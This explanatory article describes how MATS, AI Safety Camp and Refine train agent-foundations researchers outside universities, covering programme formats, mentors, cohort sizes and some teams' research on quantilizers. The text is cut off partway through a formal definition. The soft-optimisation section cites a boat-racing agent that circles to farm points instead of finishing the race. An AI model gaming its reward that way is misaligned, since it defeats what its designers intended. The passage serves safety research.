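# How MATS, AI Safety Camp and Refine train agency theorists outside universities

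## What do agency theorists study, and why is much of their training outside universities?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety, which is research on keeping advanced AI systems from doing great harm. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to try to explain what an agent is and what would make a powerful one safe. Agency theorists work on agent foundations or closely related theory. Since about 2021, many newcomers have learned this work in programmes of about three months instead of through a doctorate, the usual training in most sciences. Two of these programmes, MATS and AI Safety Camp, still run. Refine ran once, in 2022.

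Alex Altair, who has worked on agent foundations independently since 2022, roughly describes an agent in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) as an entity that does something like maximising a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), and that has something like a model of the world and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. Each "something like" marks a missing definition. Altair compares the theory he hopes for to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about motion, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which settled what counts as computation. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave, but does not expect to prove an AI system safe. Most sciences advance by building things and testing them, but he argues that with a very powerful AI there may be no second attempt, so researchers have to rely more on theory.

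The drawback is slow feedback. Altair expects even incremental results to take years, and a reader of his agenda replied by asking how anyone would know whether the progress was real. Unlike an experimenter, who can at least see whether an experiment worked, a theorist has to judge whether a definition captures the idea behind it. Beginners mostly learn to make that judgement from other people.

### Goals and world models on the inside

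Agency theorists study when a system that behaves like an agent has goals and a world model inside it. Decision theorists have long had a partial answer. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can take them through three swaps, hand back the original apple and keep three pennies. Coherence theorems generalise this example. If no alternative to a strategy does at least as well in every situation and better in some, then the strategy amounts to choosing the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), summed over outcomes *o*, for some probabilities P and some utility function U.

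"Amounts to" refers only to behaviour, though. A table that lists the right action for every possible history of observations would also meet the condition, even though neither P nor U appears in it.

John Wentworth, another independent researcher, proposed in *Selection Theorems* (2021) to study agents' internal structure directly. A selection theorem describes the internal structure a system must have if some process selected it for behaving well in some class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition in a market. Wentworth wants to know what data structures represent the system's goals and beliefs, what passes between those structures and the environment, and how the whole system is embedded in the physical material it is made of. He suggests starting from specific cases, such as asking whether a general theorem about agents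 explains why animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains. He also asks whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and this "agent-structure problem" later became an AI Safety Camp project.

Wentworth recommended the programme especially to newcomers because it divides into many separate pieces. Someone can start on one without first reading all the literature on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Altair would also like a practical test for whether a trained system contains an agent, which would help people who evaluate real systems for safety.

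A 2025 proof showed that sufficiently general agents contain world models, and Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow at a newer programme called Dovetail, has worked on extending it to non-deterministic agents that see only part of their world, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*.

Even if the world model exists, its concepts might be nothing like human ones, and then nobody could point to "what people want" inside it. The natural abstraction agenda addresses this problem. Its guiding hypothesis is that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as *tree* rather than the position of every atom in the tree. Its researchers want a theory of when one mind's concepts translate into another's.

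### Agents inside the world they reason about

One problem in the study of agency is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, avoids this problem. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so a world that contains AIXI is not computable, and AIXI does not consider it. AIXI acts on its world from outside, as a player acts on a video game. Altair finds the model useful for comparison, but he wants a system whose state can include the agent.

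Putting the agent inside the world it reasons about causes several difficulties. The agent is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. Its own decision is one of the facts it is trying to predict, so considering a different action means considering what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. The agent can also alter itself or build other agents.

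Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose models of the world are incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs the truth, or something close to it, to be among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set K of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy π that maximises the minimum, over every μ in K, of the expected utility E[U | μ, π]. Such an agent can use a rule it knows for the even-numbered digits of a sequence even if it has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. The method is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Shallow Review's *Theory* page, part of an online catalogue of the field, describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want, and that specifies what it means for two such agents to be aligned.

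The remaining agenda, whose older name is "tiling agents", concerns trust between an agent and its successors. A safe system might rewrite itself into an unsafe one. To prevent this, an agent could build only successors that it can prove safe, but Löb's theorem limits what it can prove. The theorem implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that reasons in such a system therefore cannot certify a successor merely because the successor proves its own actions safe in the same system. It could certify a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic would be weaker than the last. In autumn 2026, Abram Demski's group of trainees at MATS worked on a related topic, which MATS describes as the conditions under which humans can justifiably trust AI systems.

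### What a doctorate gives, and why few could get one in this field

A doctorate normally gives a beginner several years of paid time, an advisor, fellow students, examination by people who know the subject, and a credential. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave gives most weight to learning how to develop research ideas and tell good ones from bad. He thinks people who hope to lead research usually learn this much worse on their own. Someone who instead wants to become a strong contributor to experiments should, he thinks, join a good team as an engineer.

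Agent foundations fits badly into this arrangement. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth argued that the field has no paradigm, meaning that researchers lack both the answers and the right way to pose the problems. In a settled science, an advisor can give a student accepted problems and methods. Wentworth thought the field's existing ones were inadequate and wanted people who weren't committed to them. He also criticized academic grant-writing, where, he wrote, people routinely invent a story about how their research will help the world. He never went to graduate school, and by late 2021 he was living on grants that each took about a day to apply for. He advised others that they would probably need graduate-level knowledge but not the degree.

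Teachers were also scarce. In February 2018, Tom McGrath and five co-organisers proposed the first AI Safety Camp in *AI Safety Research Camp*, giving the small number of experts available to train newcomers as one reason. Four years later, in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers of MATS named mentors' time as their limiting constraint. Universities could hardly avoid this shortage, since they too needed experts to advise students. Some doctorates in the early 2020s were explicitly on alignment, for instance at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, but they were rare.

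It is also not obvious which university department should house the subject. The essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* explains why. Scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, but the very powerful agents that worry agency theorists have mostly not been built. Unlike mathematicians, agency theorists also need their theorems to correspond to something real.

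None of these writers counted university places, and Wentworth was recommending a career he had already chosen. Their accounts explain why people looked outside universities, but are weaker evidence of how many departments would have rejected a good student.

Working alone had its own disadvantages. Altair compared the stage of his research to the start of a PhD, but without an advisor or teammates, and he kept a log to check how he spent his weeks. Feedback comes mainly from asking other researchers, as Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* points out, and a beginner usually doesn't know any. Funding could also depend on who a researcher knew. Wentworth relayed a fund manager's view that applicants usually won grants by showing real understanding of the problem in their application, having a reference from someone the fund already trusted, or having public writing good enough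 to stand in for a reference. Wentworth expected newcomers to have to rely on their writing.

### How MIRI trained people before 2020

The field and its training both began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. From 2015 MIRI ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer reasoning. The fifth programme, in August 2019, lasted sixteen days at a venue in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI (2019) described it as an extended retreat for mathematicians and programmers, with free food and lodging. Participants got an overview of CFAR's material and a broad grounding in MIRI's perspective on AI safety, and spent several days researching open questions with MIRI staff. The skills taught included "deconfusion", the habit of noticing where a seemingly coherent argument is not coherent.

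Two weeks is enough time to meet researchers and find out whether one likes the work, but not to finish much. MIRI also took on research interns. CHAI (2018) lists seven participants from MIRI at a weekend workshop for interns that August, including Evan Hubinger, Linda Linsefors and Alex Appel. Hubinger became the first mentor at MATS, and Appel went on to work with Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism. Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp a few months before the workshop. MIRI had put €3,223 towards the first camp, which cost €11,572 in total according to accounts that Linsefors and a co-author published. The newer programmes therefore developed partly among people whom MIRI had trained or funded.

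According to a June 2022 note in its research guide, MIRI was hiring less and was not currently running its AIRCS workshops, another of its routes in for newcomers. Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence* has a copy of the guide.

### MATS, AI Safety Camp and Refine

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, pairs each trainee with a mentor who is an established researcher. The mentor supervises work close to their own research agenda, which is a chosen set of problems and a view of why solving them would help. MATS began as a program for alignment theorists, but theory is now one of seven tracks. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021.

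AI Safety Camp puts trainees into small teams. Each team has a research lead, who proposes the project and does not have to be senior. The first camp was a ten-day gathering with no teachers, and the current one is online and lasts three months.

Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator at the London AI company Conjecture, for people who wanted to start their own agendas in conceptual alignment research. This is alignment work done mainly by argument and formal modelling, and it is a broader category than agent foundations. Five people took part, and Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) announced that no further cohort was planned.

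The main dates are these:

- 2015: MIRI and CFAR hold their first summer fellows programme.
- April 2018: five teams meet on Gran Canaria for the first AI Safety Camp.
- August 2019: MIRI and CFAR hold the fifth summer programme.
- Late 2021: the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, tries out MATS for six weeks, with Hubinger doing all the mentoring, as it reported in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*.
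- Summer 2022: MATS runs its second round with six mentors, Wentworth among them.
- Autumn 2022: Refine's only cohort finishes. MATS recruits for the winter with a longer list of mentors, which in *SERI MATS Program* includes Kosoy and MIRI's Nate Soares.
- September 2024: Altair, with a grant to pay one other person, advertises *Work with me on agent foundations*. The effort later takes the name Dovetail.
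- January to April 2026: AI Safety Camp runs for the eleventh time, with the projects that *AI Safety Camp 11* lists.
- May 2026: Dovetail closes applications for a ten-week fellowship in agent foundations and world models, which *Research Fellowship (2026)* advertises to applicants in the UK.
- 28 September to 4 December 2026: MATS holds its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year that *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced.

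## How does a theory stream in MATS work?

A stream in MATS consists of one mentor, or a small group of mentors, and their trainees. MATS provides offices, housing and support staff, while the mentor chooses the trainees and the kind of research the stream does. Two trainees in the same cohort can therefore have quite different experiences. Abram Demski's stream in the autumn 2026 theory track is a useful example because it focuses on agent foundations. Demski is best known for *Embedded Agency*, a paper he wrote with Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

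### Getting in

Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort closed on 7 June. In the first stage, applicants filled in a general form and chose one or more of MATS's tracks. Those who got through took the track's tests and could apply to as many of its streams as they liked. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. After a central review, streams could add their own tests, such as a writing sample or a work test, before final interviews and offers. MATS sends referees questions instead of asking for letters. It may disqualify applicants who let a language model write any part of the application without permission.

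MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety. For the theory track, it looks mainly for evidence that someone can do hard formal work, preferably written work that a mentor can read. It also wants people who can cope with problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". Good applicants have included mathematicians, theoretical physicists, computer scientists, economic theorists and philosophers who use formal methods.

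Demski lists his own requirements for applicants on his stream's MATS page, *Abram Demski*. They must be able to read and write proofs and know some probability and expected utility theory. He prefers people who also know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. Knowledge of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, matters less to him.

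Demski judges an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. The formula would rule out anyone with no skill in one of the two, but he might still take a deep philosopher with almost no mathematics, who would probably struggle to write or check proofs, or a deep mathematician with no philosophy, who could have trouble seeing which theorems are worth proving.

Mentors have set their own tests since 2022. That year, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, applicants had to answer a separate set of questions written by each mentor they wanted to work with. The organisers also planned a two-week "research sprint" with the mentor to test the fit before anyone moved to Berkeley for the summer. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was still using a research sprint to select people in winter 2023–24. He admitted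 30 people to a month of online training and kept 10, mostly based on the sprint, which they did in pairs.

Mentors can be very selective. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 15% of 429 applicants got in that winter, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The summer before, one mentor found no application good enough and took nobody. MATS's stated policy was to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one, because mentors had so little time. In a MATS survey, 95% of mentors expected an additional trainee to slow their own projects.

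MATS also chooses its mentors before its trainees, so a newcomer can learn agent foundations there only if MATS has already accepted someone to teach it. In 2023–24 the criteria included how much a mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and its "exploration value", the chance that it would open up a new approach if the existing ones failed. The exploration criterion presumably helps theorists, whose work is speculative. Competition among mentors has since grown. MATS reports that 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 trainees for winter 2025, when the cohort had room for about 80. MATS set up an independent advisory board to help choose mentors.

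### Ten weeks with Demski

Trainees in Demski's stream start without a fixed project. He tells them where his own research stands, asks what interests them, and aims to agree on a topic by week 2. They have some freedom to choose the project, within the stream's general subject of trust in AI systems.

Demski works on trust because he thinks a proposed safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. He wants researchers to keep track of the assumptions they need and connect them rigorously, though he doesn't expect anyone to prove absolute safety from no assumptions. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do this when one agent has to rely on another. Past observations are a weaker guide than usual in that case, because an intelligent agent can break a previously robust pattern and may do so deliberately. He begins with an agent trusting itself, which is simpler than a human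 trusting an AI system but still difficult. More speculatively, he also tries to guess what practical advice the finished theory would give and to turn those guesses into experiments on current AI systems.

By default, each trainee meets alone with Demski for an hour a week over ten weeks, and the whole group meets for another two hours a week, sometimes with outside collaborators. He is willing to agree on a different arrangement. MATS expects forty hours of work a week, so trainees spend most of their time without their mentor.

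Even so, this is more contact than many MATS trainees have had. MATS tells trainees in every stream to expect at least an hour a week. Rocket and colleagues found that trainees in winter 2023–24 reported their mentors spending a median of two hours a week communicating with them, though that figure covers all kinds of research. Demski's three hours are only planned, and his trainees share two of them. He stays in Grand Rapids, Michigan, during the programme, and MATS's offices are in Berkeley and London, so most of the meetings are presumably by video.

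Other mentors in the autumn theory track offered different kinds of supervision. Richard Ngo, who works on how groups of agents can act as a single agent, planned to spend about two days a week with his trainees in person. Patrick Butlin, whose stream is about whether AI systems could matter morally, offered to meet online for an hour each week and answer questions by message. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who study how neural networks represent the world, arranged to teach their trainees the necessary theory in person early on.

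### Working in the mentor's office

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, runs its stream from its own offices. Its research is theoretical but isn't agent foundations. ARC wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. For example, researchers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. ARC looks for algorithms that estimate this average from the network's internal structure instead. A trainee might develop such an algorithm for a small network, or look for a case where someone else's proposed algorithm fails.

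ARC pairs each trainee with one of its researchers. The two meet for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. ARC expects a typical trainee to spend about a quarter of their time, roughly ten hours a week, collaborating with other people or learning about their research. Most trainees work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. An ARC trainee who gets stuck can ask a researcher down the corridor, whereas Demski's trainees have one main collaborator in another city. According to an older version of his advertisement, they could expect to work mostly with him, and with one another only where their topics overlapped.

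ARC chooses projects to suit both its research goals and the trainee's preferences. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists an interest in ARC's wider agenda and a possible interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027 among the essential requirements. The stream is therefore partly a way of recruiting staff, whereas Demski's advertisement doesn't mention a job.

### Research managers

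MATS employs research managers to help with the parts of a project that mentors have little time for. They meet most trainees and mentors weekly and help with research strategy, obstacles, coordination and grant applications. One has a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning, while another trained as a lawyer and used to run a lobbying group, so a trainee in a theory stream can't assume that their manager can check a proof.

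MATS originally kept this kind of help separate from the evaluation of trainees. In winter 2022–23 it introduced a team, Scholar Support, to coach trainees on planning, productivity and careers. The meetings were optional, and the coaches didn't normally talk to mentors. Mentors helped decide who could stay on after the main programme, and their opinion might also reach funders. MATS worried that trainees would hide difficulties from the person best placed to help, so the coaches didn't share what they heard with anyone who evaluated trainees.

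MATS relaxed that separation a year later. In autumn 2023 its staff tried a system with the trainees of Ethan Perez, an experimental researcher. Each trainee had a compulsory weekly meeting with a manager, who asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the trainee needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The manager turned the answers into a weekly report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the system for the next cohort.

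Mentors now learn about problems sooner, but they also endorse trainees for further funding, so a trainee may be more guarded with a manager who writes reports than with a coach who doesn't. MATS had said it would ask for trainees' consent before passing summaries on, which partly addresses this concern. Trainees could take health problems and personal conflicts, including conflicts with a mentor, to a separate community manager, and Rocket and colleagues wanted those conversations kept apart from evaluation "when appropriate".

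Most trainees who tried the new system liked it. Of the 56 who answered the final survey in winter 2023–24, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median trainee thought the help gained them ten productive hours over the programme and valued it at $1,000. One trainee, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, said they got enough guidance from another trainee and their research manager. The hours and dollar figures are trainees' own estimates, and few of these trainees can have come from theory streams, as more than half of the cohort's final presentations were about the inner workings of neural networks.

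### The research plan, the final work and the extension

Trainees traditionally submit a research plan halfway through, which in a ten-week programme is about three weeks after Demski's deadline for agreeing on a topic. In winter 2023–24 they had to name the danger that motivated their research, explain how the work might reduce it, and set out a project with specific goals. Ten former trainees marked the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. MATS wanted trainees to practise thinking about strategy and to produce something they could reuse in a grant application. Some mentors in the previous cohort had told their trainees to give the plan low priority and focus on the research.

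By the end of the program, theory trainees are expected to produce something concrete, such as a paper, technical report, conceptual essay or formal result. They present it at a symposium. In winter 2024, everyone gave a ten-minute talk. In winter 2026, when the cohort had grown to 87, several teams gave talks and everyone contributed to a poster session.

Some algorithms learn about an environment by modelling it as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. They slow down as the number of states grows, and that number can be exponentially large even when the automaton has a short description. In Vanessa Kosoy's stream, Ali Cataltepe, a trainee in the winter 2023–24 cohort, worked with Kosoy on a language for building automata out of simpler parts, which reflects the length of the description better than the number of states does. In a paper that MATS lists among the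 cohort's research, they proved that the resulting machines run in polynomial time under certain conditions.

MATS expects many theory trainees to keep refining their results after the ten weeks, and it pays some of them to do so in an extension phase. Trainees now apply for an extension of six to twelve months, which they can spend in Berkeley, in London or at home. They continue to receive mentoring but work more independently. The extension for the autumn 2026 cohort begins in December.

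The extension used to be shorter. MATS's *Program Overview* listed the summer 2024 extension as about four months, from 9 September to 20 December. Trainees who took the extension earlier that year told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the main programme and were far from having publishable results. Most of them were doing experiments, and a theorist who takes several weeks to find the right definition would, if anything, need the extra months more.

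MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply for an extension. The share of a whole cohort that stays on is lower because not everyone applies. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 trainees applied, and MATS had accepted 36 of them (57% of the cohort) when Rocket and colleagues wrote. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the marks for the research plan, and whether the trainee had already found funding elsewhere. Such funding gave MATS an outside opinion on the research, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which both make grants for AI safety.

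### How the format changed

The trial in late 2021 required less original research from trainees. According to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the final exercise was to write a clearer, longer version of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum. Hubinger picked the posts, and participants signed up for the ones that interested them. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for MATS, which it described as a two-month programme of supervised research.

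The summer 2022 cohort was the first on a larger scale. The announcement named six mentors, but MATS now says the cohort had seven, with 31 trainees. The trainees spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. During the online weeks, they were to spend about ten hours a week reading about and discussing a particular research agenda, then do the research sprint. They were to receive $6,000 for completing this part and $16,000 at the end of the summer.

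Thomas Larsen spent that summer with Wentworth and the following winter with Nate Soares. In *Thomas Larsen*, a testimonial on the MATS website, he estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He says he would otherwise have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked the mathematics, without his own view of which parts of the problem were important. A testimonial from someone who went through MATS twice is weak evidence about a typical trainee.

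In summer 2023, trainees began with a month of remote study that included a general course on alignment, but about a quarter of them attended none of its discussion groups. Many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some told trainees to give the course low priority. The next winter MATS dropped the course, citing time constraints and trainees' feedback, and only Nanda's trainees still had a month of training beforehand. Everyone else had weekly discussions of AI strategy alongside their research, though 51% of trainees would have preferred fewer of them.

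Since then the main programme has usually been ten to twelve weeks of full-time research. Someone who joined a theory stream in 2022 could expect to spend the first month reading up on the mentor's agenda. Demski's trainees have to choose a topic within two weeks, so it helps to know the decision theory before they arrive.

### Cohorts and mentors

MATS has roughly quadrupled in size since summer 2022. MATS and its staff published most of the counts below after the cohort had started or finished. The summer 2024 figures appear in *Kai Fronsdal*, MATS's profile of a former trainee, and MATS announced the summer 2026 figures in advance. For winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues give the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another.

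| Cohort | Trainees | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2025 | about 80 | about 40 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

There were fewer than two trainees per mentor in 2026, compared with more than four in summer 2022. Many mentors now work in teams, though, so the ratio doesn't show how much attention each trainee gets.

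Only a handful of the mentors have worked on agent foundations:

- Summer 2022: John Wentworth.
- Winter 2022–23: Wentworth, Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy. *SERI MATS Program* also named Richard Ngo and Andrew Critch, another researcher with an interest in the theory of agents, when it announced the cohort.
- Summer 2023: Wentworth.
- Winter 2023–24: Kosoy, who joined too late for the original announcement.
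- Summer 2025: Ngo. One of his trainees, Su Lee, worked on a theory of agency meant to apply at every scale, according to MATS.
- Summer 2026: Demski and Ngo. In MATS's *Richard Ngo*, Ngo asked for people with strong mathematical backgrounds who had read his work on coalitions of agents, and said he would select mainly for clear reasoning.
- Autumn 2026: Demski and Ngo again.

The cohorts missing from this list may also have had such a mentor. But nobody on the list appears in every cohort, so a trainee who wanted to work with a particular theorist could easily have applied in a year when that theorist wasn't mentoring.

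The next cohort runs for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Applications closed on 6 September. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six streams in the theory track. Ngo, ARC, Butlin, and Riechers and Shai are returning to run four of them. Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali run the fifth, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser runs the sixth with Orr Paradise. Demski is not on the list, so Ngo's is the only stream clearly about agent foundations. MATS is also recruiting for a residency that will take up to 30 people a year, and its winter intake starts in early 2027.

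## What can an AI Safety Camp team do in three months?

An AI Safety Camp project starts with a proposal from its research lead. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the organisers ask that leads have some research experience. They help turn each accepted idea into a plan and publish the plans together in the autumn. People then apply to the projects that interest them. The lead reads the applications, chooses the team and runs the project online from January to April.

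In 2026 AI Safety Camp expected each team member to work ten hours a week and attend a weekly meeting, a workload that could fit around a degree or a job. That comes to about 130 hours each over three months, compared with roughly 400 in ten weeks at MATS, so a team of six has about as much time in total as two MATS trainees. Two theory teams, in 2023 and 2024, described in detail how they spent the three months. Neither finished what its lead had hoped to, but both ended with a more precise question than they started with.

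### Research leads instead of mentors

In January 2024, two of the organisers appealed for money to keep the camp going in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024). In the discussion that followed, Linda Linsefors wrote that after MATS has matched the strongest applicants with well-known researchers, there are still dozens of people who could supervise a project and hundreds who would be worth supervising. The camp therefore lets anyone apply to lead a project.

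An inexperienced lead with an inexperienced team could easily waste three months. Linsefors replied that it is much easier to run a project you proposed than to mentor people in general. The camp also requires leads to write a plan in advance and do part of the work themselves.

She rejected few projects. A lead needed a reasonable plan and a consistent account of how the work might reduce the danger from AI, and the project could not carry a large risk of harm. She thought the solution to alignment might well be an idea nobody had had yet, which organisers could miss if they picked only the ideas they liked. Applicants had to judge for themselves whether a plan was worth their time. One participant in the 2023 edition told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

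A participant who comments online as Laplace recalled that established mentors proposed the projects for the 2022 edition, and thought it was the only edition with many such mentors. The camp then moved to research leads for 2023 and 2024.

### Soft optimisation in 2023

Jeremy Gillen's team of six studied soft optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without pushing it as far as possible. Soft optimisation is a response to Goodhart's law. People can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an AI system a simpler proxy, and a system that maximises the proxy may do badly on what they meant. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

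Gillen had already worked on the problem at MATS, with Wentworth as his mentor. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, he proposed that an agent should estimate how reliable its proxy is and limit its optimisation accordingly. He suggested using a quantilizer to set the limit.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, introduced quantilizers in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ that people have some reason to trust and that gives a probability to each possible action. For example, γ could be based on how likely a human would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction *q*. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to γ. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches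 0, it approaches an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

The advantage is a limit on unforeseen harm. Suppose each action *a* has a cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative and that the designers don't know. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes *a*. Actions below the cut-off get probability 0. Those above it get γ(*a*)/*q*, because the probabilities of the surviving actions have to be scaled up to add to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off gets something in between. So for every action,

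*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ γ(*a*)·*c*(*a*) = E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. Suppose the base distribution has a 0.1% chance of picking an action that causes a disaster with a cost of 1, and all other actions have a cost of 0. The base distribution's expected cost is then 0.001, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%, which could happen if the proxy rewards them. With *q* = 0.001, the bound rises to 1, the cost of a certain disaster, so it guarantees nothing.

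Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A strategy that took some action *a* more than γ(*a*)/*q* of the time would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes several choices. If harm can come from a combination of two actions, and the agent quantilizes each separately, the factor is 1/*q*² instead of 1/*q*, or 10,000 instead of 100 for *q* = 0.01. The bound also assumes that hidden effects are only costs. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits that offset large hidden harms, the base distribution may look safe on average, while a quantilizer keeps the harms and loses the benefits.

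Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by human players as the base distribution. The quantilizers did better than a maximiser on all three, but clearly beat plain imitation on only one, for which the theory gave no guarantee. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the pinball game, where the theory did give a guarantee.

Gillen's team planned to look for better versions of the quantilizer. According to its write-up, *AISC team report* (2023), the team spent most of the camp on the earlier question of when it is a mistake, from the designer's point of view, for an agent to maximise expected utility.

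The team wrote the proxy value of an action as *U*(*a*) = *V*(*a*) + *E*(*a*), where *V* is the true value and *E* is an error that averages out to zero. The proxy is right on average for any action fixed in advance, but it tends to overrate the action with the highest score, because choosing the highest score favors positive errors. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and each score is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest score will almost certainly be 1, although the action that received it is worth 0.

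An agent that understands the errors can correct for this by choosing the action with the highest E[*V*(*a*) | *U*], the true value it expects given all the scores, rather than the action with the highest score. The team showed that this estimate is right on average, even for the action the agent picks. In the example, the agent would expect 0 from the winner and would not be disappointed. An agent with ideal beliefs therefore doesn't need soft optimisation.

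Several toy examples showed how large the correction can be. In one, the typical size of the error varied randomly from action to action. Very high scores then came mostly from very noisy measurements, and the actions with the best expected true value had modest scores. In another, the team varied how often extreme values and extreme errors occurred. The expected true value stopped rising with the score only if the errors' tails were heavier than those of the true values and at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution.

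But real agents won't have ideal beliefs. Nobody knows how to write down a correct prior over what people value, and the calculations would be too hard even if someone did. An agent with approximate beliefs maximises an approximation to the right objective, so Goodhart's law applies again. Adding beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are wouldn't solve this, because those would be approximate too. The team made a simulation in which some actions were safe and others had unreliable scores, and the problem returned when the agent had to use estimated beliefs.

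The team argues that the case for soft optimisation rests on errors in the agent's beliefs, since uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. This is a useful clarification, although Demski had already made the central argument in an essay that the team cites. The team did not show that a soft optimiser copes better with bad beliefs than an ordinary maximiser. When it published, it was still working on experiments and said it was still confused about what a correct prior would have to contain.

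The team also had some smaller results. It restated the definition of a quantilizer so that it applies more easily to continuous sets of actions. It also pointed out that stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, is a soft optimiser if the step size stays fixed. The parameters keep moving around a minimum instead of settling there, and they spread out more when the steps are larger or the batches of data are smaller.

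Benjamin Kolb, a member of the team, led a follow-up at the 2025 camp. His team built practical versions of quantilization and compared them with the usual method, which rewards a system for a high score and penalises it for departing from a reference policy. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* reports that quantilization did better in both settings they tried, one a standard reinforcement-learning task and the other involving language models. The team had trouble finding settings with a suitable reference policy, so these two results don't show how widely the method would work.

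### The agent-structure problem in 2024

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team working on Wentworth's agent-structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. The team defined agent-like structure roughly as a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to choose between those results.

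The team's formal set-up has a policy π and an environment, each with its own internal state. At every step, the policy receives an observation from the environment, updates its memory and outputs an action, which changes the environment. Like AIXI, the policy is separate from its world. The team accepted this simplification because the problem seemed much harder for an agent inside its environment.

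Next, the team imagined running every policy in a large class through every environment in another class. A function perf(π, *t*) measures how well a policy has done across all the environments by time *t*, and len(π) is the length of its shortest description. The policies of interest are those that do well and are not too long:

POL(*t*, *r*, *n*) = {π : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *n*}.

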